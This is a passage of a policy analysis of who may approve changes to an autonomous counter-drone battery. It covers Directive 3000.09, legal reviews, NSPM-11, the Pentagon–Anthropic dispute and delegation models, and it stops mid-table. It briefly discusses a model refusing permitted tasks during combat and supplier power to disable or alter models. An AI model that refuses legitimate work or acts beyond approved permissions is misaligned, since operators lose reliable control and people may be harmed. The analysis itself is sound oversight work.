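C would turn the battery into an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A weapon modified to become autonomous normally needs a senior review, but the exemption for defending a staffed base can cover C. The exemption applies only if an operator can stop the gun before the damage becomes unacceptable, the targets are materiel, and the gun is intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. A raid by twenty armed drones clearly qualifies, but a single camera drone hovering at the edge of the zone for half an hour probably does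 not. If the staff leave automatic fire on all day against any drone, the exemption may no longer cover the battery, so the permission for C should name the kind of attack that allows automatic fire.

C is thus the most important change so far, and a senior official may never see it. The drafters presumably wanted to exempt defensive guns from a slow review, because a person cannot approve every shot at a swarm. The drawback is that the quality of the decision depends almost entirely on the tests.

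D falls outside the exemption because the people who launch the drones are not materiel, and because firing at them does not intercept an incoming drone. If the battery selected these people itself, it would need senior review before development and again before fielding, or a waiver. Calling the target "the launch vehicle" would not make D exempt. A parked van is materiel, but firing at it is still a different mission from stopping a drone in the air, and the battery would be choosing a target that probably has people in or around it.

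If an operator selected each person, the battery would still be semi-autonomous, and the directive would exempt even D from senior review. This is a gap for anyone using the directive as a model. D changes the mission, the targets and the legal questions whether or not an operator selects each person, so a careful force would treat it as a different system.

| Proposal | While an operator approves each shot | With automatic fire under supervision |
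|---|---|---|
| A: zone to 5 km | A setting if tests covered 5 km; otherwise new testing | The same, as long as the zone still counts as local defence |
| B: new class of drone | New testing; no senior review | New testing; no senior review within the base-defence exemption |
| C: automatic fire | Does not apply | New testing of the new operating state; no senior review against time-critical or saturation attacks |
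| D: people who launch drones | New testing and legal review; no senior review under the directive | A different system, which needs senior review |

If the base adopts A and C together, it should test them together. Tests of A with an operator in charge do not show that automatic fire is safe at 5 km, because the operator may have been catching the classifier's mistakes.

### Legal reviews and the British approach

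A modified weapon may also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a *new* weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not mention modifications, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, recommends also reviewing an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function. The guide is not binding, and states conduct their reviews differently.

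The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but the directive is more explicit on this point. It requires legal reviews of the intended acquisition, procurement *or modification* of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Read literally, this would require a lawyer to look at every software patch, so in practice someone must decide which patches need review.

Learned agents make that decision harder, because the legal answer can depend on performance. Suppose lawyers cleared the battery on evidence that its classifier mistakes one harmless aircraft in a thousand for a drone. Once the supplier retrains the classifier, that figure applies only to the old version. If the lawyers had written the highest acceptable error rate into their opinion, the testers could check the new version against it and return to the lawyers only if it failed. D would need a fresh opinion in any event, because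 a weapon that chooses people as targets raises legal questions that shooting down a quadcopter does not.

The counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth signed in September 2026 limits repeat safety reviews. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's copy of the Pentagon release, once a weapon has passed a safety review, the services are not to review the same set-up and "use case" again unless a material change brings a new risk. The release gives no threshold for a material change either. ExecutiveGov reports that approving offices must also reuse clearances and test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. This saves time when two bases are alike, but it could mislead reviewers if, for example, a gun passed its tests over an empty range and the next base lies beside an airport. The phrase "use case" should prevent this if reviewers take it to include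 the surroundings.

Britain, a party to the Protocol, assesses changes by risk. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers military AI in general, not only weapons. It applies throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Under this approach, A might go to a more senior official at a base near a town than at one in a desert, although the edit is identical. The American exemptions don't distinguish between the two locations. However, a risk rating depends on the people who write it, and a team can avoid more senior review by rating its own change as minor. The American exemptions leave less room for this because they depend on whether an operator selects the target and whether the target is a person.

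### The overdue update and what Congress learns

These American rules may soon change. NSPM-11 ordered an update on 5 June 2026, but the update had apparently not appeared by early December. A Pentagon memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, but Vincent's (2026) account of it, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, mentions no revised directive. The department may have finished a text without releasing it. Until one appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the five matters, the exemptions or the waiver will survive.

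NSPM-11 gives little indication of how the updated directive will treat modifications. It calls for the directive to ensure that forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and to be consistent with the memorandum's policies, including the restriction on what suppliers may alter. The update could therefore extend the directive, which now mainly covers officials and commanders, to suppliers.

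The new Autonomous Warfare Command could also complicate the division of duties. The services, the special operations command and defence agencies develop weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders must keep their use within the approval. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" and to start operating by October 2027. If it gets those authorities, one headquarters could both modify drones and seek permission for the modifications. The special operations command already combines such roles, but this arrangement would strengthen the case for an outside check on what counts as "substantial".

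The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver. The act for 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of waivers under the directive. Under these requirements, Congress learns of decisions after officials have made them and cannot block them. The requirements also do not cover changes that never reach senior officials. If the base adopted C under the exemption, it would need no waiver or senior approval, so the committees might never hear of it.

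In a June 2026 letter about the directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon what protects civilians in host countries from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit accidents with such weapons to undermine American access to foreign bases. A government that hosts the battery may therefore care a great deal about a change that American rules treat as routine.

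### How suppliers change what a system may do

A supplier can affect a weapon's behaviour by delivering an update that changes what the classifier recognises. It can write a usage policy into the contract, such as a ban on using its software to select people, or train a general-purpose model to refuse certain requests. If the customer reaches the model over a network, the supplier may also be able to replace it or cut off access. The supplier can stop sending updates, which leaves the customer to face new threats with the old version.

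A usage policy is an instructed permission addressed to the customer, who can break it and face a lawsuit. A refusal trained into a model takes effect during operation, but the model may still refuse a permitted task or carry out a forbidden one. Only a technical cut-off, such as withdrawing the service, is an enforced permission.

Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any update that changes the battery's algorithms, even if a supplier wrote it. But the rule works only if the force knows about the update. A classifier stored on the battery stays the same until somebody installs a new one, whereas a supplier can change a model on its own servers without the force installing anything. The directive also covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a language model that helps staff analyse intelligence or plan operations, even though such a model can influence many decisions about the use of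 force.

NSPM-11 is broader. It requires that no company be able to "materially modify" an AI system, or to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" one that forces depend on, without federal knowledge and approval. A company could therefore violate the policy by having this ability, even if it never used it. The memorandum does not define "materially". It also leaves unclear whether a model that refuses some tasks "prevents use", or whether the government has approved such refusals by signing a contract that describes them. If a company shows a pattern of conduct that conflicts with these policies, agencies must direct the termination of its contracts to the extent the law permits.

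NSPM-11 in effect tries to take away suppliers' power to tighten what a system does once the government depends on their product.

### The Anthropic dispute

The memorandum followed a public quarrel over this power. The Pentagon had used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. It wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who should decide which uses were allowed.

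After negotiations failed, Hegseth publicly ordered the department on 27 February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

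The Pentagon argues that it cannot rely on a product whose maker may stop it from working. Military use must stay within the law, but the Pentagon holds that elected officials and the officers under them decide which lawful uses are necessary. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views, violating its constitutional rights to free speech and due process, and that the evidence did not support the designation. It also argued that the department contradicted itself by wanting Claude to remain available for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. The department could have taken the milder course of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, as the Yale Journal on Regulation notes, it used a rarely invoked supply-chain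 law.

The courts have split, partly because they considered different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Judge Rita Lin ruled the parallel designation unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to a news report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

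On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered necessary and within the contract. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions and "no quarrel" with the Californian conclusions, but held that the law depends on what a company does and that a designation does not require a bad motive.

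Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's report quotes her as saying that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk. Her distinction is useful beyond this lawsuit because a customer can plan around a limit it read before signing, but not around one that a supplier adds in secret. The majority would answer that a company able to build in disclosed limits can also build in secret ones.

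The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep Anthropic's products out of defence work, but it does not bar them from the rest of the federal government. It may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

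Outsiders have supported both sides. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies cannot promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also argued the department announced its conclusion first and found its reasons later. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

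### Allied dependence on F-35 mission data

Governments can be suppliers too. Many American allies fly the F-35 fighter, which relies on mission data files that describe the radars and other emitters it may meet in a particular region. The jet compares signals from its sensors with these files to identify threats. The United States controls most production of the files, much of it at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Britain, Australia and Canada have a joint laboratory for their own files, but it is on the same base.

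In March 2025, the United States briefly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also switch off their F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. Even if that is true, the F-35 still depends on new mission data. Without it, the jet can take off and fire, but it will recognise fewer enemy radars as the enemy introduces new ones or alters those it has. The pilot's rules of engagement would not change, but the pilot might no longer be able to identify a target well enough to satisfy them.

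The danger for an ally is that the supplier will stop modifying the system, so forbidding modifications wouldn't help. The ally would need its own staff, tools and intelligence to produce the files. Israel negotiated unusual freedom to fit its own systems to its F-35s, but most buyers have accepted the dependence in return for a cheaper aircraft that works well with American forces.

### Restraint on a government or failure in combat

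People who favour suppliers' limits see them as a check on governments, because a company that refuses to support a use forces the government to look elsewhere, which takes time and may make the matter public. The Anthropic dispute did turn an argument over contract terms into a national one, but it gives little evidence that such a limit prevents the use itself. The Pentagon denied wanting to use Claude for the two excluded purposes, so there may have been nothing to prevent. One company's limit also stops working when a rival sells a similar model without it, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in models from several vendors. The United States can restrain an F-35 operator far more effectively, because no rival can supply the data.

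Legitimacy is also a problem, because voters did not choose the company and it may relax its limits when a large contract is at stake. It may still be right about a particular danger, especially one that comes from its own product. A manufacturer that knows its model often misidentifies people has a good reason to forbid its use for selecting them, and a commander would want to hear that reason.

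The Pentagon fears that a model could fail in combat, and this could plausibly happen. A model that refuses to help with attacks on people might also refuse to help a crew decide whether the figures beside a drone launcher are civilians. During a raid, the crew would have no time to try to change its answer or find another model. However, the appeals court only had to decide whether the department's fear was reasonable, which did not require finding that Anthropic had ever disabled a model during an operation. The fear is a good reason to test a model for refusals before relying on it, but a weaker reason to exclude the supplier from work unrelated to weapons.

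Much of the conflict disappears if the supplier states its limits before the contract begins and cannot alter the version in use on its own. The supplier can still refuse a sale or a renewal. The force knows what it is buying, tests the model's refusals along with everything else, and puts each update through its own change control. For the battery, this would mean that the base tests a new classifier before using it, and that the contract already bans selecting people when the staff first think of D.

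This arrangement delays urgent repairs. If the supplier discovers that the installed classifier mistakes air ambulances for drones, the battery will keep making the mistake until the force approves the new version or tightens the battery's permissions. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report such a fault immediately, so that the base can at least switch off automatic fire while it tests the repair.

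## Choosing between local and central authority

After a repaired classifier passes its tests, someone still has to decide whether the battery may use it. Extending the firing zone or adding a firing mode requires the same kind of decision. The base commander could decide in an hour or two, while a headquarters on another continent might take days.

### The case for each side

Local authority is fast because requests handled on the base don't have to wait for headquarters. The local commander also has knowledge that is hard to put into a message. The crew may know, for example, that the slow objects that appear every morning are gulls following a fishing boat. An enemy can also jam or cut the link to headquarters, and a unit that needs permission to change its rules must then keep the old ones. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a study of nuclear and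 cyber weapons, Feaver and Geers quote the retired US Air Force general Dave Deptula, who wanted forces to "give engagement authority to the people who are closest to the problem".

But headquarters may know things that the base commander may not, such as that the host government is about to renegotiate the base agreement, that an ally's helicopters will cross the new firing zone tomorrow, or that the president is trying to calm a crisis with the country whose drones the battery would shoot down. Headquarters also has more lawyers and can see how a change at one base would affect the units next to it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a similar split in companies. Firms usually keep advertising and union bargaining at the centre, because these affect the whole firm, and leave manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions.

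In "Rules of Engagement" (1991), the political scientist Scott Sagan described two dangers in setting such rules. Rules that are too loose may lead a unit to start or widen a fight that its government wanted to avoid, while rules that are too tight may leave it unable to defend itself or carry out its mission. Moving the authority to set the rules changes which mistake is more likely. A commander who answers for the crew's lives will tend to want looser rules, and a headquarters that answers for the diplomatic consequences will tend to want tighter ones.

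### Eisenhower's pre-delegation of nuclear weapons

Governments have faced this choice with nuclear weapons, where the stakes are far higher. A command system is "delegative" if lower commanders have the means to use the weapons, and "assertive" if political leaders keep those means. Peter Feaver called the underlying difficulty the always/never problem, because the weapons must always be ready when leaders want them and must never be used by accident or without permission. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third aim and note that a measure that serves one aim often damages another.

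President Eisenhower delegated some authority over nuclear weapons. An authorisation dated 22 May 1957 let American forces use them "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or whoever was acting for him. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and told the Pentagon to brief the commanders so that they would all understand the text the same way. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

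This kept the weapons usable if a surprise attack killed the president or cut his communications. It cost almost nothing, whereas a network that could survive every attack would have been prohibitively expensive. It was also legally safer than letting a general take over the president's powers, because the commander would be carrying out an order the president had already given.

The arrangement depended on the commanders' integrity. They had to be able to act without a code from Washington, so no lock could enforce the president's conditions, which were in effect instructed permissions. A commander who ignored the conditions could have issued a launch order that looked genuine to all subordinates. General Curtis LeMay, head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. A president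 might have preferred to wait, even if that meant military losses, to avoid a nuclear war.

Conditions that leaders write in advance may also fit the emergency badly. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers asked him to change a plan that called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. They wanted the option of responding against only one country, and of answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the pre-delegated authority. No commander ever used that authority, but this is weak evidence that delegating it was safe, because the emergencies it was meant for never happened.

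In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that systems that let lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has crossed an established red line. The political scientist Vipin Narang also focuses on timing in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019). He objects to sorting states into assertive and delegative ones, since every state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3?* adds that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, because they cannot risk their weapons failing when the worst happens.

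A counter-drone battery is a much better candidate for pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers think the case is stronger for defensive weapons, which must be used quickly to be effective and put less pressure on the enemy to escalate than a strike on its territory would. Both reasons apply to the battery, but it fires over a host country, and possible damage to allies was what troubled Eisenhower most about nuclear pre-delegation.

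Their advice on cyber attacks is that a defender may block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it, but should identify the attacker before any significant retaliation. By that reasoning, a base commander could have authority over firing at incoming drones, as in proposals A, B and C, but not over attacking the people who launch them, as in D.

### Formal and real authority

The officer with the right to decide may have little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole call the right formal authority and the effective control real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate the possible plans. If the superior finds out which plan is best, she chooses it. If she learns nothing, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

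Some invented figures illustrate what headquarters gains and loses by giving the base the formal right to decide. Suppose the best plan is worth 100 to headquarters, and the plan the base likes most is worth 60 to headquarters on average. Headquarters finds its best plan 30% of the time, and the base finds its favourite 50% of the time. If headquarters keeps the right to decide, it can expect 51, of which 30 comes from plans it finds itself and 21 from accepting the base's proposals when it has found no plan of its own. If it gives the right away and nobody works any harder, it can expect only 45.

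But a base that nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. In this example, delegation is the better choice once the base's success rate rises above 70%, leaving aside the extra work. For the battery, investigating might mean studying every near miss to find out whether 3 km is too short.

Central approval is also a weaker check than it looks when the approver is busy or rushed. Aghion and Tirole show that overloaded superiors approve many poor plans because they have no time to study them, and that they check plans less carefully when decisions are urgent. An officer whose plan would not survive scrutiny may therefore have a reason to submit it late, though Aghion and Tirole do not analyze this case formally. A subordinate whose aims differ from the superior's may also withhold information that would help the superior overrule him. Requiring approval from headquarters could therefore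 add two days of delay and hardly any scrutiny.

They also describe a compromise called contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts work without approval. The superior can stop the work later but loses something by doing so, so she intervenes only if a lot is at stake. Under this arrangement, the base could move its zone to 4.5 km, report this at once and keep the new limit unless headquarters objected. This is reasonable for a distance, which the crew can change back in seconds, but bad for a change whose first mistake could bring down a helicopter.

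### When a biased commander beats an uninformed headquarters

Suppose headquarters can either leave a decision to a commander who knows the situation but wants something slightly different, or make the decision itself with less information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies this choice. The simplest version takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let θ be the setting that would be best for the force as a whole. The loss from any other setting is the square of its distance from θ, so a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. The commander knows θ but prefers a setting that is higher by b, which is his bias. He therefore chooses θ + b, and the loss is b². Headquarters has no bias but does not know θ, so it does best to choose the average value. Its expected loss is then the variance of θ, written σ², which is the average squared distance from the average.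 Delegation is better when

b² < σ².

For instance, suppose the best firing distance is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5 km, and loss is the square of the error in kilometres. If headquarters chooses 4 km, it is right a third of the time and 1 km out otherwise, so its expected loss is about 0.67. A commander who always chooses a distance half a kilometre too long causes a loss of only 0.25, so headquarters should let him decide. If he always chooses a full kilometre too long, the loss is 1 and headquarters should keep the decision. Headquarters does better by delegating when the commander's bias is below about 0.82 km.

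In practice headquarters can ask the commander what he sees, but a commander who wants a bigger zone has a reason to exaggerate the threat, so headquarters will discount his report. Dessein found that delegation works better than relying on such reports, as long as the two sides' aims don't differ too much relative to the centre's uncertainty. A direct feed from the battery's sensors would strengthen the case for central authority, because it reduces that uncertainty (σ²) without depending on the commander's account.

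He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the centre worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. This raises doubts about the procedures NATO and the United States use, in which the old rule stays in force when headquarters refuses a request. One likely reason a veto does worse is that a commander who fears a refusal will ask for whatever he expects headquarters to approve, which hides what he knows. However, he assumed that the centre cannot choose what happens after a refusal. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) cites later work by Mylovanov in which a veto does as well as the best form of delegation if the centre chooses the fallback. For example, headquarters could decide beforehand that a base whose request for 5 km is refused gets 4 km in daylight instead of staying at 3 km.

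Sometimes headquarters does not know how likely each situation is, so it cannot calculate σ². For that case, *Random Cap* (2026) finds, again with squared losses, that the best rule limits the agent with a randomly chosen cap. An armed force is unlikely to set a gun's range at random, but a fixed cap is much the same as the upper limit of an approved range. The bias may also vary with the situation. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that it can be better to let the agent decide freely in mild situations and control the rest, provided that the bias in mild situations is small enough to tolerate. A base commander might therefore set the zone freely on an ordinary day but not during a crisis with a neighbouring state.

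Headquarters can also reduce b. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) treats training, culture and internal controls as ways of moving an agent's aims partway towards the principal's. A commander judged only on how many drones get through will want a wider zone than one who also has to answer for wrong shots.

### Adding the cost of delay

The comparison of b² with σ² leaves out time. For a change that affects only one unit, a second comparison can include it, using four quantities:

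- h is the harm per hour while the outdated rule stays in force.
- T is the time to approval, in hours: Tl for local approval and Tc for central approval.
- p is the chance that the approved change is wrong: pl if the local commander approves it and pc if the centre does.
- D is the damage that a wrong change causes.

Local approval has an expected cost of hTl + plD, and central approval costs hTc + pcD. Local approval is therefore better when

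h(Tc − Tl) > (pl − pc)D.

The left side is the harm that faster approval prevents, and the right side is the expected damage from the additional mistakes. If the commander is *less* likely than headquarters to be wrong, the right side is negative and he should always decide.

Harm and damage must be measured in the same unit, such as the loss of one parked helicopter. Suppose drones that get past the old rule destroy one helicopter every 50 hours on average, so h is 0.02. The base needs 2 hours to approve a change and headquarters needs 48, a difference of 46 hours. The base gets 10% of such changes wrong and headquarters 4%, a difference of 0.06. Waiting for headquarters then means losing 0.02 × 46 = 0.92 more helicopters on average. Dividing this by 0.06 gives a break-even D of about 15. Headquarters should make the decision when a wrong change would do more damage than the loss of about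 15 helicopters; otherwise the base should.

If headquarters answered in 12 hours instead of 48, the break-even D would fall to about 3. Headquarters should therefore keep more of the decisions when it can answer faster, so a drive to shorten approvals, such as Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, does not have to move authority to lower levels.

### Extending the zone and allowing automatic fire

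The table applies the formula to proposals A and C. All its figures are invented, and each row assumes that local approval saves 46 hours.

| Case | h | Error gap (pl − pc) | Break-even D | Assumed D | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: zone to 5 km, tests already cover it | 0.02 | 0.005 | 184 | 10 | Base |
| A: zone to 5 km, no tests beyond 3 km | 0.02 | 0.15 | 6 | 10 | Headquarters |
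| C: automatic fire, ordinary week | 0.02 | 0.06 | 15 | 200 | Headquarters |
| C: automatic fire, week of heavy raids | 0.2 | 0.06 | 153 | 200 | Headquarters |

For A, the choice depends on whether the tests cover 5 km. If they do, headquarters knows little that the base does not, and the delay has almost no benefit. If they do not, the base commander would be guessing, while headquarters could call in testers. An approved range makes local authority safer because it gives the local commander the results of a central review.

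C stays with headquarters even when the raids are ten times as harmful. The worst mistake it could lead to is shooting down an aircraft with people on board, and the gun may fire again before the supervisor stops it. But in the week of heavy raids, the base would lose about nine helicopters by waiting 46 hours. Pre-delegation for raids by more than ten drones would prevent most of those losses, because headquarters would have studied automatic fire beforehand and the commander would only have to judge whether a raid met the condition. He could still misjudge that, but counting drones is much easier than assessing the safety of automatic fire during an attack.

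### A change that goes to many units

The formula covers one unit, and copying a wrong change to others can multiply the damage. Suppose that only one base faces the new drone but all 20 bases with the same battery receive the change. Waiting would harm only one base, while a wrong change would do damage at all 20, so the break-even damage per base drops from about 15 helicopters to less than one. If all 20 bases face the new drone, waiting also does 20 times as much harm, and the break-even figure returns to about 15.

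Even if headquarters makes mistakes less often than individual bases, each of its mistakes can affect every base at once. Suppose 20 bases each decide alone, with a 10% chance of error. We would expect about two to get it wrong, and if their errors are independent, it is almost certain that they won't all fail together. If headquarters instead sends one change to every base with a 4% chance of error, there will be fewer failures on average, but there is a 4% chance that every battery fails at the same time. No base could then cover for its neighbour, and an enemy who discovered the fault could exploit it everywhere.

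This matters most for proposal B, which may require a retrained classifier. Each base can choose its own firing distance, but a supplier will usually deliver the same classifier to every base. Whoever approves it should count every battery that will run it, including those that did not ask for a change.

### Where the formula fails

Averages are a poor guide when harm is irreversible. If the battery kills the crew of an allied helicopter or sets off a war, no number of destroyed drones will make up for it. Choosing a value of D for such an outcome is a political and moral decision that a base commander should not make alone. A force can set a ceiling on harm and have the central authority decide on any change whose worst plausible result exceeds it, however much damage the delay may cause.

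The error rates are often unknown as well. The staff can count the drones that got through last month, but they have no such record for a new change or a retrained classifier. If the gap between pl and pc could be anything from 0.01 to 0.2, the break-even D could be anything from 92 to about 5, and the formula will leave many cases undecided. Tests can narrow the range, but until they do, a cautious force would use the largest plausible gap, which sends more decisions to the centre.

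If the link breaks and nobody can reach headquarters, Tc has no upper limit, so the formula favours local approval for *any* change, however dangerous. Eisenhower's planners faced that problem and decided in advance what commanders could do if they were cut off. The base needs a similar list, written in advance, which should include the permissions that must stay unchanged until the link returns.

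The formula also leaves out the enemy's choices. If an enemy learns that a few raids lead the base to switch to automatic fire, it can send cheap drones to provoke the switch when civilian aircraft are nearby. The harm per hour would then look high when widening permissions was most dangerous.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery there had failed to track the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

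The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for a calculation. The error grew as long as the system stayed on. After first detecting a Scud, the Patriot calculates where to look for it next, and the error shifted this search area away from the missile. After eight hours, the shift was about 55 metres. After about 20 hours, the missile was outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and its search area was off by nearly 690 metres.

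| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot project office in Alabama receives Israeli data that show the shift after 8 hours |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Most of the delay in getting corrected software to Dhahran came from delivery, although people sometimes cite it as a case of slow central approval. The project office produced and released the correction in five days. The software then took ten more days to arrive, which Army officials attributed to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. It would not have arrived any sooner if the battery's commander had been allowed to approve it. When a force estimates Tc, it therefore has to include delivery and installation,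 since each software change during the war also meant shutting a Patriot down for at least one to two hours.

The crew could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. A restart every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day, but the crew did not know they needed to do it. Army officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot long enough to lose a target. They did not use the Israeli figures to work out when tracking would fail, although simple proportion gives 20 hours. American commanders had also decided not to use portable data recorders, because they feared that these might shut the system down. The Israelis did use them, and that is how the fault was found.

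A clearer warning might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because tracking the Scud would not have guaranteed a hit. Still, a message sent ten days before the software arrived, telling crews to restart every few hours, would have given them a chance to intercept the missile. The battery could have acted at once on what the centre knew, so the most urgent task was to pass that knowledge on.

### Evidence from software companies and Ukraine

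Civilian software firms provide some evidence on whether outside approval prevents bad changes. DORA, now a Google research programme, surveys people who develop and run software. Its 2019 report found that firms requiring approval from an outside board or a senior manager released software more slowly, with no sign that fewer of their changes failed. In the formula's terms, the delay was real while the gap between pl and pc was close to zero. Aghion and Tirole's account of overloaded superiors would explain this result, since an approver who doesn't understand a change can only approve it without scrutiny.

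The DORA findings transfer poorly to weapons, however. Respondents report their own firms' performance, and Google sells cloud services to the same industry. Firms with fragile systems may also add approval steps because their changes fail, which would hide any benefit of approval. A wrong shot is also irreversible, unlike a bad web release, which a company can often reverse within minutes. The surveys are a good reason to check whether a central approver ever catches errors, but they do not justify removing the approver.

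Ukrainian technicians in workshops near the front change drones' radio frequencies and control software when Russian jamming changes, and they often work directly with the developers. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. That figure shows how much drones matter, but not how much of their effect comes from quick local updates rather than from their numbers or skilled pilots. Units and manufacturers also have more reason to publicise the updates that worked than to count those that lost drones, so how often local updates fail remains unknown.

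The formula suggests why local updates make sense there. When jamming makes a drone useless, h is very high, and a bad update to the radio of a cheap attack drone may mean losing only a few drones. This reasoning would not apply to an update that changes how a drone chooses its targets, because a mistake could kill civilians or friendly soldiers.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon plans to centralise part of this work. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. He complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", The Straits Times reported. The planning team intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, according to Vincent.

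The command is still a concept, according to the National Law Review. The president can create it under existing law, but Congress may have to pass legislation to give it the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. A small Pentagon office for unmanned systems is already coordinating investment and developing a new way to buy these weapons, but the military services still control most of the money and purchasing.

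These plans would centralise ownership, meaning who pays for the systems, who develops them and who decides what the services buy. They do not in themselves stop a base commander from setting a firing zone. But ownership affects the software layer, because a single owner is more likely to give every unit the same classifier and update them all together. That owner could pool the records of every battery and catch faults that no single base would notice, much as the Israeli data revealed the Patriot's fault. It would also spread its own mistakes to every unit, and a headquarters handling requests from the whole force could easily become the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

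A rival proposal from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. In-house testing could make central approval faster and less error-prone, but the command would then be judging its own updates.

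## How urgent changes are approved and released

A command that tests its own updates might approve them in days, but a base under attack may need a change the same night. Armed forces have several ways to approve urgent changes faster than ordinary requests. Most of these move some of the checking to before the emergency or after the release, with the risk that nobody ever does it.

### Five ways to save time

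| Method | What it saves | What it skips | How misuse shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation | The whole request, once the trigger occurs | A fresh decision by headquarters about the actual situation | Many reports just above the trigger; the permission stays on after the emergency |
| Approved range | A review of each new value | Tests of combinations that the reviewers did not foresee | The setting stays at its limit for months |
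| Interim approval | The wait for the remaining tests | The evidence those tests would provide | Renewals that cite no new tests |
| Reuse of another unit's results | Repeated tests | Differences between the two places | The cited tests used another software version or other surroundings |
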